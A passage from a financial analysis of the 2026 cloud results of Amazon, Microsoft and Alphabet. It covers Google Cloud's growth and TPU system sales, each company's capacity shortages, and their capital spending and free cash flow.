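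Hood acknowledged that the forecast depends heavily on engineering. The September quarter's efficiency gains will carry over, but Microsoft is counting on finding more, because some of the outside capacity it had planned to use will not arrive until the first half of 2027. Such gains are harder to schedule than server deliveries. Hood said engineers try many ideas and some fail. Token prices could also change during the quarter. But Azure beat expectations in both the June and September quarters, so growth could exceed 50%.

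The year-over-year comparison becomes harder in 2027, as it does for AWS. To still be growing at 50% a year in the June quarter, Azure would need revenue of about $44 billion, which means growing nearly 11% in each of the two quarters after December. The delayed capacity should help. Hood gave no figure for Azure's growth beyond December, but warned that it would depend on when new capacity and efficiency gains arrived, and that it would be measured against the quarters in which Azure's growth had begun to accelerate.

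## Google Cloud: 103% growth and the part played by chip sales

Google Cloud's growth has accelerated more than either rival's. Its growth rate was 34% in the September quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. A year later it was 103%. The March figures below come from Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth* and the investor site Belcourt. The June margins come from Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July earnings call with a Chinese summary.

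| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue a year earlier | Growth | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $20.0 billion | $12.3 billion | 63% | 32.9% | 17.8% |
| April–June | $24.8 billion | $13.6 billion | 82% | 35.6% | 20.7% |
| July–September | $30.7 billion | $15.2 billion | 103% | 36.2% | 23.7% |

Google Cloud's revenue grew by about 24% from the previous quarter in both the June and September quarters. In the September quarter, Azure grew by 12.7% and AWS by 8.9%. Google Cloud is the smallest of the three, but its quarterly revenue rose by $5.9 billion, while AWS's and Azure's each rose by about $3.7 billion. Some of Google Cloud's increase came from selling TPU systems, a kind of sale that AWS does not yet make.

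### Operating margin

Google Cloud's costs rose by 69% over the year while its revenue doubled, so it turned 48% of the extra revenue into operating income. Its operating margin was 11 percentage points below AWS's a year ago, and the gap is now 2.5 points. Investors had worried that the margin peaked in the June quarter, according to a note by Melissa Otto of S&P Global cited in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

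The comparison with AWS makes Google Cloud look somewhat better than it should, because Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, without bearing the full cost of developing it. Alphabet books the cost of developing its general AI models at company level. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google Services, the segment that contains Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion in the quarter. Google Services and Google Cloud, which earned $11.1 billion, made $50.3 billion between them, but Alphabet's operating income was only $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference covers model development and other items, such as corporate costs and Alphabet's experimental businesses.

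Alphabet expects some pressure on the margin in the December quarter, when it will use more computing capacity from outside suppliers, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a machine-assisted Chinese translation of the October call. In July, Alphabet's managers said such capacity was expensive in the short term but worth buying to serve large customers.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after hours, probably for reasons other than Google Cloud. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors wrote that the cloud business had done what it was supposed to do and that the problem was "everything else", mainly slower growth in search.

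### From renting TPUs to selling them

In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said Google would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories, financial trading firms and users of high-performance computing. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the first systems reached customers' own data centres in the June quarter and brought in a small amount of revenue. Google still kept most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out.

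Kurian said Google Cloud had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers by October. Many of them probably still rent the chips rather than buying them, because he described these customers as starting on Google's cloud platform and spoke of them "scaling their use into TPU systems" in the future.

Google is also supplying systems through other companies. It recently announced a partnership with Oracle, which runs a rival cloud, and an agreement with Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider. Google holds a minority stake in Crux AI and has a $16.8 billion contract with it, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

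### How a sale differs from a rental

Google Cloud Platform earns revenue mainly from usage fees and subscriptions, according to Alphabet's annual accounts. Google therefore records this revenue gradually, as customers use the service. When it sells equipment, it records the revenue once the customer takes control of the equipment, which may be on delivery.

Suppose Google can either sell a TPU system for $1 billion or rent it out for five years at $80 million a quarter. If it sells the system, it records the full $1 billion in one quarter. If it rents the system out, it eventually collects $1.6 billion but records only $80 million in the first quarter, less than a twelfth of the revenue from the sale. In the second quarter, the rental adds another $80 million, while the sale adds nothing unless the customer also pays for support.

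These prices are invented, but the profit on the sale is based on an analyst's estimate. Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak estimates that Google earns a 30% gross margin on TPU systems, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

Chip sales also make growth less even. If a large delivery slips from late September to early October, all of its revenue moves into the next quarter, whereas a rental that starts two weeks late loses only two weeks' rent. Because Google sold no TPU systems in 2025, all revenue from them currently counts as growth. From the second half of 2027, they will add to Google's growth rate only if it delivers more than it did a year earlier. An annualized run rate is also less useful for sales than for rentals, because it assumes that Google will repeat one quarter's deliveries.

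Nowak's 30% is a gross margin, from which Google still has to pay for research, sales staff and administration. The operating margin on systems must therefore be below 30%, compared with 36.2% for Google Cloud as a whole. In July Alphabet's managers said they expected system sales to put pressure on Google Cloud's margin in the short term. The margin still rose by 0.6 percentage points in the September quarter, so the rest of the business probably improved by more than that. If systems brought in $3 billion at a 30% gross margin, for example, the rest of Google Cloud had an operating margin of at least 36.9%.

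Selling systems also ties up cash, because Google has to buy components and assemble the equipment before it can deliver and bill for it. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion in June, according to Webull, and to $13.3 billion in September. Kurian said signed contracts cover all of the TPU inventory. The cost of TPUs that Google builds for its own data centres counts as capital expenditure rather than inventory.

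The $10.9 billion increase in inventory since December gives a rough idea of future TPU sales. If it were all finished TPU systems, Google could sell them for about $15.5 billion at Nowak's margin. Some of it is surely components, which Google would have to spend more on before delivering them, so the eventual sales could be larger.

### How much of the growth came from TPU systems

Alphabet called the contribution of TPU systems to the quarter's growth "meaningful". Kurian said that growth without them was "very, very strong" and that Google Cloud Platform produced "the vast majority" of revenue, but he gave no figures for any of these claims.

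His earlier remarks don't settle the matter either. In September he told an investor conference that Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of the nearest hyperscaler's, according to the Russian news report *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (ServerNews, 2026). He can hardly have meant systems alone, because Google had only just begun to deliver them, while Amazon's chips business was already running at more than $25 billion a year. The claim makes more sense if it includes TPUs that customers rent.

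The best clue from Alphabet came in July from its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* quotes her as expecting "a relatively small portion" of the revenue from existing sales agreements in 2026, increasing towards the end of the year, and the vast majority later, mostly in 2027. This is compatible with a "meaningful" contribution in the next quarter because she was comparing 2026 with the full value of the agreements. A small part of a very large order can still be a lot of money for a business with revenue of $30.7 billion a quarter.

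Nowak's forecast from August fits both descriptions. He expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems, measured by the electrical power they draw, in the second half of 2026, and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 for $84 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, sales in the second half of 2026 would come to about $8 billion, or $4 billion a quarter if split evenly. Since Ashkenazi expected sales to increase towards the end of the year, the September figure would probably be below $4 billion. The forecast predates the results, though, and Google may have delivered sooner or later than Nowak assumed.

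The table below shows how fast the rest of Google Cloud would have grown at different assumed levels of TPU system revenue. It is a sensitivity calculation, not an estimate. It treats the June quarter's system sales as zero, so the growth rates in the third column are slightly too low.

| Assumed TPU system revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth of the rest from a year earlier | Growth of the rest from the June quarter | Systems' part of the year's revenue increase |
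|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103% | 24% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 96% | 20% | 6% |
| $3 billion | 83% | 12% | 19% |
| $5 billion | 70% | 4% | 32% |

Each $1 billion of system sales accounts for about 6.6 percentage points of Google Cloud's growth. System sales would have had to reach about $8.3 billion for the rest of the business to have grown only as fast as Azure, at 48%. That is slightly more than Nowak's forecast implies for the whole half-year, so Google Cloud almost certainly grew faster than Azure and AWS even without these sales.

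It is much less clear that the rest of Google Cloud was still accelerating. Total growth rose from 82% in the June quarter to 103% in the September quarter. System sales of about $3.1 billion, well within the range that Nowak's forecast allows, would explain the entire increase. If those sales were $1 billion, the rest of the business also sped up considerably.

The $5 billion case looks unlikely because it would mean the rest of Google Cloud grew only 4% from the June quarter, after growing about 24% in the quarter before. A capacity shortage could cause a sudden slowdown, but customers' use of Gemini was still rising quickly, and Kurian would have been exaggerating to call growth without systems "very, very strong". A figure between $1 billion and $4 billion fits the evidence better and would put growth without the systems at 76–96%.

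### The rest of the growth

In any of these cases, most of the increase in Google Cloud's revenue came from the cloud platform. Pichai said the main drivers were AI infrastructure, which includes rented accelerators, and AI solutions such as models and tools for building agents. He had named the same two drivers in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Growth was 82% then, while system sales were still very small, which is good evidence that Google Cloud did not need hardware sales to grow far faster than its rivals.

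Kurian also said that ordinary cloud services were strong and that Google Cloud now has 18 product lines that each bring in more than $1 billion a year.

Use of Gemini grew even faster than revenue. Google's own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for customers using its API (the interface that lets other companies' software call a model), 40% more than in the previous quarter and more than four times as much as a year earlier. The newest models came too late to affect the quarter's results. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October and announced a stronger model, Carbon, on the day of the results. Argon's use on Google's developer platform grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as Gemini 3's had, despite a shortage of computing capacity, so the new models could improve results in the December quarter.

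Large companies are buying more as well. Customers that were using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, in the September quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending on it a year later. Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use it, though that figure can include companies that spend little. Consumption varies widely between customers. Over twelve months, more than 2,600 of them used at least 100 billion tokens each, and about 75 used at least 10 trillion.

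Kurian, like Jassy, argues that customers who build agents also buy more computing, storage and databases. Neither said how much customers typically spend on these for each dollar they spend on a model. But both companies report strength in AI and in ordinary cloud services at the same time, which is consistent with the argument.

Some of Google Cloud's growth came from acquisitions and so was not organic. The main one is Wiz, a cloud security company that joined Google Cloud in 2026 and so contributed nothing to the year-earlier figure. Wiz would need about $760 million in quarterly revenue to account for even five percentage points of the 103% growth, so its effect can only be modest unless it is a very large business.

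Wiz may matter more for profit. In April Alphabet expected it to lower Google Cloud's operating margin by a low single-digit number of percentage points, according to Belcourt. If Wiz lowered the margin by one to three points in the September quarter, Google Cloud's margin would have been roughly 37–39% without it, close to AWS's 38.7%. Demand for security products is also growing, which Kurian attributes to the rising risk of cyberattacks. He says more than 95% of Wiz's customers are adopting its AI features.

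### Whether system sales belong in a cloud comparison

There is a reasonable case for counting sales of TPU systems. Customers can get computing for AI by renting TPUs or buying them, and the chips and much of the software are the same. If a customer switches from renting to buying, Google loses the rent, so a comparison that left out the sale would show Google's business shrinking even though the customer was using as many of its chips as before.

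Google also has a limited supply of TPUs, so it cannot rent out the systems it sells. Pichai said in July that the company would expand sales in line with those limits and with what it needs to develop its own models. Selling systems probably reduces Google's rental revenue. The sensitivity table subtracts the sales without allowing for this, so it understates how fast Google could have grown as a pure cloud provider.

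One argument against counting chip sales as cloud revenue is that cloud customers pay the provider to house, power and repair the machines, and to replace them when they become outdated. A company that buys a TPU system does most of this work itself or pays someone else to do it. Nvidia sells accelerators and networking equipment for AI data centres on a much larger scale than Google, but analysts do not treat Nvidia as the world's largest cloud provider.

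Counting the sales can also mean counting the same computing twice. Suppose another cloud provider buys a TPU system from Google for $1 billion and rents it to its own customers. The rent is cloud revenue for that provider. If Google's $1 billion also counts as cloud revenue, the market total includes both the price of the machine and the rent that pays for it. This is a practical problem now that Google is working with Oracle and Crux AI, and it is the strongest reason to leave system sales out when calculating cloud market share.

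It makes sense to count a TPU wherever it is installed when comparing who supplies the world's AI computing. That comparison should also include Nvidia's chips, and it would be better to measure computing power than revenue, because selling a machine and renting it out produce very different revenue in any one quarter.

Google Cloud's 103% growth in the September quarter is too high a figure to compare with other clouds because it includes chip sales, and roughly 76–96% is closer. Separating out chip sales will matter far more in 2027. Nowak's forecast of $84 billion in chip sales that year averages $21 billion a quarter, about two-thirds of Google Cloud's entire revenue in the latest quarter. Even if the rest of Google Cloud stayed at about $28 billion a quarter, Google could report average quarterly cloud revenue of $49 billion in 2027, roughly 60% above the latest figure. Amazon's plan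 to sell Trainium from the end of 2027 could make AWS's growth harder to compare in the same way.

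## How short of capacity each company was

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet said during 2026 that demand for computing exceeded what they could supply. This affects how to read their growth rates, because a provider with nothing left to rent out can grow only by adding capacity, getting more out of its machines or raising prices.

### What must be in place before capacity earns money

A provider first needs land, permission to build on it, and electricity. A large AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, enough for a few hundred thousand homes, and the local grid may need new power lines and substations before it can supply that much. That can take years, so some companies generate power on site, often by burning gas. The building also needs a lot of cooling, because accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

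The computing equipment usually comes last. An accelerator needs very fast memory next to it, and manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. The servers also need CPUs, ordinary memory, storage, and a network fast enough for thousands of accelerators to work on one calculation. Engineers then install and test everything before a customer can use it.

A provider can rent out only as much capacity as its scarcest input allows. If a site has power for 100 megawatts of equipment but the provider has received only 60 megawatts' worth, it can rent out only 60 and earns nothing from the other 40 megawatts of power and floor space it has paid for. Leaving chips idle for lack of electricity can cost more, because chips become outdated within several years while a grid connection keeps its value.

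Companies often describe capacity in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) of electrical power. The figure may refer to power that a provider has contracted for, power that a finished building can receive, or power that working machines draw. These stages can be years apart, and only the last brings in revenue from usage.

### Amazon

In July Jassy said that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. Millward also quotes him as calling the demand AWS already had for 2028 "striking". Amazon had just raised its planned spending for 2026 to $220 billion, and Jassy said even that would not be enough. Not all of that money will become cloud capacity, because some of it goes to robots and satellites (ABC News, *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates*, 2026).

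In October Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. That is about 6,200 accelerators a day, or 2.3 million a year. If each one needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, a year's installations would need roughly 2.3 to 4.5 gigawatts.

Amazon reports that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, so the 14-second claim is plausible. But the claim doesn't show that AWS is building faster than it did last year. It is also a poor measure of how much computing AWS gained, because a recent Nvidia chip can do several times as much work as an older Trainium chip.

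AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the twelve months before its October 2025 results. Jassy said on the earnings call that this was more than any other cloud provider had added, according to Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*. The two totals overlap by about nine months, so adding them would count most of the capacity twice. Because they are nearly equal, AWS must have added about as much in the last quarter of 2025 as in the last quarter of 2024. The pace of building was high but hardly rising at that point.

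AWS's power capacity will have to grow faster if the company is to meet its plan. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports that by October 2025 AWS had twice as much power capacity as in 2022 and expected to double it again by the end of 2027. That would mean raising annual growth from about 26% to about 41%, because the second doubling would take two years instead of three. Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon had planned its spending for the next eight to ten quarters and could see very large capacity deals, some measured in gigawatts, into 2029.

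Jassy has described capacity as a combination of power, data centres and chips. In 2026 he singled out memory, whose higher price was the main reason for the extra $20 billion of spending. Amazon can still get memory if it pays more, so the high price is not quite a bottleneck. However, Amazon also worries about supply. On the October call, its investor relations chief listed memory chips among the things that could affect results, according to 鲍's translation.

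The shortage goes beyond accelerators. Two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton CPU capacity for 2026, and AWS refused. Selling it all to them would have left none for other customers, so the requests are better evidence of strong demand than of the size of AWS's shortage.

### Microsoft

In October 2025, Hood expected Microsoft's shortage to last at least until the fiscal year ended in June 2026, according to CIO Dive, and it has lasted longer than that. She said at the time that "we have been short in Azure" and that revenue could have been higher, though she found it hard to say by how much.

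By July 2026 Hood was giving no estimate of when Microsoft's capacity shortage might ease. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company, reports that new capacity was bringing in revenue immediately. In October Hood again said demand exceeded supply.

Microsoft was still building quickly. It opened 24 data centres in the September quarter, according to the Chinese news report *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). On its July call, Microsoft (2026) had reported 31 for the June quarter and 88 for the whole fiscal year, an average of 22 a quarter. However, the number of data centres is a poor measure of capacity, since one large AI site can use more power than many small data centres together.

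Gigawatts are a more useful measure of capacity. Microsoft (2026) reported on its January call that it had added nearly one gigawatt in the December quarter, and in July it reported adding another. It had also nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use, and in the September quarter it cut that time further for its newest Nvidia systems. Shortening this step helps only when the building and its power are ready, so at least some of Microsoft's sites must have been delayed by installation.

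Hood said in October that Microsoft's bottleneck was the capacity it rents from other providers. Some of the rented capacity that the company expected in the September quarter will now arrive between January and June 2027, the second half of its fiscal year. Azure still beat its forecast because efficiency gains made up for the missing capacity.

The delays also lowered Microsoft's capital expenditure, which Bishop reports was $45.2 billion against a forecast of more than $50 billion. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hood linked the lower figure to late deliveries. If a supplier hands over a leased facility late, both the capacity and the lease cost move to a later quarter.

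Microsoft spent less than expected partly because some spending was delayed, and it forecasts spending of more than $50 billion in the December quarter. An analyst quoted by Gelonghui (格隆汇) therefore gave Microsoft too much credit by saying that it had ended the debate over AI spending with faster growth and lower-than-expected spending.

Microsoft expects the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, but the shortage could continue after that if demand grows by more than the deliveries add. Herrera reports that Microsoft has also struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models, so a shortage in Azure partly reflects how much capacity Microsoft keeps for itself.

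### Alphabet

Alphabet has even more competing uses for its chips. It uses TPUs to train Gemini and run features in Search and other Google products, and it rents them to customers through Google Cloud. It also sells TPU systems from the same supply, so Pichai has tied the growth of those sales to what Google's own models need.

The shortage continued into October, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon without enough computing capacity to meet demand. Alphabet plans to use more capacity from outside suppliers in the December quarter, which could expose it to late deliveries like those Microsoft has had. AWS should be less exposed because it relies less on such suppliers, though its own construction projects can also run late.

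Google is short of computing but still sells TPU systems, possibly because the buyer provides the building and the electricity. If Google has more chips than powered space for them, a sale earns money from equipment that would otherwise sit idle. Its plan to use outside capacity fits this explanation. But Pichai also described the supply of TPUs as limited, so a lack of space can't be the whole reason.

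Some buyers probably wouldn't rent the chips anyway. A financial trading firm may want its computing next to its own systems, and an AI laboratory with its own data centre may not need space in Google's. Selling to them brings in customers Google Cloud might never have had. Google also gets its money back much sooner by selling than by renting, which helps it pay for more chips.

Google's TPU sales take up little capacity for now, since Ashkenazi expects most of the revenue from existing agreements to come in 2027. Nowak forecasts that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of systems that year, more than four-fifths of the power capacity AWS added in 2025. If Google is still short of TPUs then, selling that many would take much more capacity away from its rental business and its own products than the sales do now.

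### Which figures can be compared

| Company | Figure | Period | What it counts | Can it be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.9 gigawatts | 2025 | Power capacity added by AWS | Roughly, with Microsoft's gigawatts |
| Amazon | Double the 2025 level | By the end of 2027 | Planned power capacity | No: not yet built |
| Amazon | One accelerator every 14 seconds | October 2026 | Chips installed | No: chips differ in power and speed |
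| Microsoft | Nearly 1 gigawatt | October–December 2025 | Capacity added | Roughly, with AWS's gigawatts |
| Microsoft | Another gigawatt | Reported in July 2026 | Capacity added | Roughly, with AWS's gigawatts |
| Microsoft | 24 data centres | July–September 2026 | Buildings added | No: buildings differ in size |
| Microsoft | Some third-party capacity | Delayed to January–June 2027 | Capacity planned but not delivered | No: not yet in use |
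| Alphabet | 0.3 gigawatts | July–December 2026 | Morgan Stanley's forecast of TPU systems sold | No: customers house and power them |

If Microsoft adds about a gigawatt every quarter, it adds roughly as much in a year as AWS did in 2025. The comparison is loose because Microsoft's capacity also serves Microsoft 365 and its own models, and the two companies may count capacity at different stages of construction.

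### Evidence from outside the companies

Cloud providers have a reason to emphasise shortages, because shortages make heavy spending look safe and slow growth look temporary. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, does not share this incentive. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, also finds that supply is holding back data centres. It lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

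These findings support Jassy's complaint about memory. They also suggest why Google can't order as many TPUs as it wants, since a finished processor is of little use until a manufacturer can package it with memory. But the IEA's account covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show which of the three companies is shortest of any given component.

Announced projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support, and the IEA expects in its outlook that some will never be built. AWS may well double its power capacity as planned, but planned capacity should count for less than capacity already connected.

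The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so the increase averages about 103 terawatt-hours a year.

One gigawatt running continuously uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year. At full load, the capacity AWS added in 2025 would use about 34 terawatt-hours a year, a third of the average yearly increase in data-centre electricity use that the IEA projects worldwide. A similar amount from Microsoft would bring the total to two-thirds. Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the Chinese companies are building too, so probably either much of the new capacity runs well below full load or the world's data centres will use more electricity than the IEA projects.

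### What a shortage means for growth rates

When a provider has spare machines, its revenue growth mostly reflects growth in demand. When it has none, growth depends on how much capacity it switches on and how much revenue it earns from each unit. If capacity rises by 30% and revenue per unit by 7%, for example, revenue rises by 39%. Revenue would be the same whether demand was 50% or 150% higher, unless the provider raised its prices.

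AWS's quarterly growth slowed from 12.4% in June to 8.9% in September, more likely because less new capacity came into use during the quarter than because demand weakened. Customers were taking new machines almost as fast as AWS installed them. Fortune (2026) reports that in July Jassy had attributed part of AWS's faster growth to the capacity it had added.

By a rough calculation, a gigawatt of capacity that arrived three months late would reduce AWS's revenue by about $3.3 billion in one quarter. That is nearly ten percentage points of year-over-year growth, about the same as the gap between AWS's growth and Azure's. AWS's annualized revenue rose by about $52 billion in the year to September 2026, or about $13 billion per gigawatt if it added 4 gigawatts over that year.

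The effect is probably smaller, because some of AWS's extra revenue came from higher prices and better use of older machines. AWS may also have added more than 4 gigawatts, and if it added 5, the same delay would subtract about eight points. Even half of that would change how AWS's quarter compared with its rivals'.

A shortage also favours smaller providers when growth is compared in percentages. Amazon and Microsoft appear to be adding similar amounts of power, and AWS and Azure added about the same revenue in dollars between June and September. That is a larger percentage increase for Azure because Azure is smaller. Its faster growth is therefore weak evidence that customers prefer it to AWS. Some customers may have chosen Azure or Google Cloud because AWS had no capacity available.

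Supply doesn't fully explain growth. Customers paid Microsoft more per token than it had expected, and AWS was able to raise prices for short-term use of older Trainium chips. Both are better evidence of strong demand than a chief executive's description of it. A provider can be short of accelerators while it has plenty of storage to sell, so supply may limit growth in some products and demand in others.

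The providers' statements may still overstate the total shortage. A customer that needs one gigawatt might ask AWS, Microsoft and Google for it, and each could count the request as demand it can't meet. When one of them supplies the gigawatt, all three requests disappear, so a shortage inflated by duplicate requests can end suddenly. The warning signs would be falling prices for older chips, or slower revenue growth while a provider was still adding capacity at the same pace.

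## What the three companies spent, and how they paid for it

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent about $170 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. The exact total depends on the definition of capital expenditure, because reports give two figures each for Amazon and Microsoft.

| Company | Headline capex | Cash paid for property and equipment | Growth in cash paid from a year earlier | Headline capex as a share of company revenue |
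|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $77.3 billion | 120% | 38% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion | 114% | 40% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $39.4 billion | 103% | 49% |

### Why reports give different totals

Amazon paid $77.3 billion for property and equipment in the quarter. 鲍 reports $75.9 billion, after subtracting what Amazon received from selling equipment and from incentives such as suppliers' rebates. Amazon uses this net figure to calculate its free cash flow. A similar gap appeared a year earlier, when some reports gave $35.1 billion and CRN gave $34.2 billion.

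Microsoft's two figures differ mainly because only the $45.2 billion includes finance leases. The choice of figure affects Microsoft's growth rate much more than its level of spending. Headline capex rose 30% over the year, which makes Microsoft look far more cautious than its rivals. But its cash payments doubled from about $19.4 billion a year earlier, based on cash flows summarized by the software company VectorShift. Microsoft attributed the difference to the timing of payments and a smaller share of finance leases, according to 凤凰网.

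Microsoft has also shifted its spending toward short-lived assets such as processors, which made up roughly half of its capex a year earlier and about three-quarters of its latest capex. Spending on them nearly doubled to about $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Directions on Microsoft (2025) describes long-lived assets as those that will support Microsoft's services for 15 years or more, including leases on large data-centre sites.

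Late deliveries from suppliers probably explain part of that fall, and they are also part of the reason Microsoft spent less than its forecast of at least $50 billion.

### Spending compared with revenue

Microsoft had the lowest capex of the three but the highest as a share of revenue, at 49%. Its finance leases account for much of the gap between it and the other two. Cash payments alone were 38% of revenue for Amazon, 40% for Alphabet and 43% for Microsoft, up from between about 19% and 25% a year earlier.

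Amazon's capex looks low as a share of revenue partly because Amazon is a retailer. Its revenue includes the full price of goods that it resells at a thin margin, so a dollar of its sales leaves less cash for data centres than a dollar of Microsoft's. Comparing capex with operating cash flow gives a better idea of the strain. In the September quarter, Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, by Rijo's calculation, while Microsoft's cash payments for capex were 68%.

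Dividing capex by cloud revenue is more misleading, though it looks more relevant, because capex covers the whole company. The result is 165% for Amazon, 167% for Alphabet and 136% for Microsoft, which makes each cloud business appear to spend far more than its revenue. Amazon's total includes warehouses, robots and satellites. Most of it goes to AWS, but Amazon gives no exact share. Alphabet's machines also run Search and train Gemini, and Microsoft's also run Microsoft 365.

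The ratio also works differently for Google than for the other two. Google Cloud's revenue includes TPU systems sold to customers, but the cost of building those systems counts as inventory rather than capex. A large sale would therefore make Google's spending look lower relative to revenue, even if its data-centre programme hadn't changed. In addition, much of the equipment the three companies bought in the quarter had not yet generated any revenue.

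### Plans for 2026 and 2027

The three companies plan to spend about $590 billion in calendar 2026. Meta, which also builds data centres on this scale but has no comparable cloud business, plans to spend up to another $145 billion, according to Herrera.

| Company | Plan for calendar 2026 | Spent by the end of September | Left for October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | About $172 billion | About $48 billion |
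| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $132 billion | $63–73 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Under $120 billion | More than $50 billion |

To keep to its plan of $220 billion in capex for 2026, Amazon would have to cut its quarterly spending by more than a third, from $75.9 billion in the September quarter to about $48 billion in the December quarter. Its capex over the twelve months to September was $210.7 billion, calculated as operating cash flow minus free cash flow, which was negative. Amazon spent about $38 billion of that in the last quarter of 2025 and the other $172 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

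That is possible if the September quarter included unusually large payments, since Amazon had averaged only about $48 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. But Amazon is short of capacity and has little reason to slow down, so it may well exceed its plan. It has already raised the plan once, in July, from $200 billion to $220 billion. It spent $128 billion in 2025.

Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 but has given no figure. Its annual spending could rise 38% above the 2026 plan without exceeding the latest quarter's pace, since four quarters at $75.9 billion would come to $304 billion.

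Alphabet's spending has risen every quarter since the September quarter of 2025, and its plan requires another increase of at least $11 billion in the December quarter. Gerut gives an expected $300 billion for 2027 but does not attribute the figure to Alphabet, so it is safer to treat it as a forecast than as company guidance. Ashkenazi promised more detail on capital spending with the fourth-quarter results.

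Microsoft's $170 billion is for calendar 2026, not its fiscal year. 凤凰网 gives an earlier forecast of $175 billion for "this year". If that also meant calendar 2026, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, about as much as it fell short in the September quarter. The most likely reason is that the late capacity will now count towards 2027, when Microsoft expects to receive it.

The growth in capex overstates the growth in capacity because some of the extra spending covers higher component prices. The cost of memory was the main reason for Amazon's $20 billion increase in July, and Hood said memory and storage had raised Microsoft's costs too, according to 陆. Statementdog's summary of Microsoft's July call reports that the company was responding to higher component prices by improving efficiency and charging more in new contracts, so customers may eventually bear some of the cost.

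### Free cash flow

Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Operating cash flow rose by 29%, or about $38 billion, but spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Most of the decline was recent. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $1.2 billion for the year to March, and for the year to June it was minus $7.6 billion.

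Amazon's twelve-month figure then fell by $34.8 billion in a single quarter, which means its free cash flow in the September quarter was that much lower than in the same quarter of 2025. Amazon had roughly broken even in that earlier quarter, so its free cash flow for the latest three months was probably about minus $33 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion and Microsoft's was plus $18.6 billion.

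Both capex and working capital, meaning money tied up in items such as inventory and customers' unpaid bills, contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after supplying $3.8 billion a year earlier. This was the main reason Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% although its operating income rose 30%. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion.

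Alphabet should recover some of this money when customers pay their bills or take delivery of TPU systems. But capex rose by $27.4 billion over the year, more than the $21.2 billion swing in working capital, and the company plans to raise capex again.

Alphabet's free cash flow over the latest twelve months was $19.7 billion, but it was positive only because the total includes a strong quarter at the end of 2025. For January to September 2026, it was about minus $5 billion. If Alphabet spends as planned, it will need at least $68 billion of operating cash flow in the December quarter to avoid negative free cash flow for the calendar year. That is very unlikely, since operating cash flow in the September quarter was $42.3 billion.

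Microsoft's spending on expansion has also reduced its free cash flow, which fell from $25.7 billion to $18.6 billion over the year. Hood expects it to stay positive in fiscal 2027. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders.

Part of the divide comes from accounting, because free cash flow leaves out new finance leases. If Microsoft had paid cash for the $7.4 billion of assets it leased this way, its free cash flow would still have been $11.2 billion. Amazon's headline figure also leaves out repayments on finance leases. In 2024, Amazon published two other measures that subtracted these repayments, and they were only $1.6–2.8 billion lower over twelve months. Leases alone are unlikely to explain why the two companies' free cash flow looks so different.

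### Borrowing and selling shares

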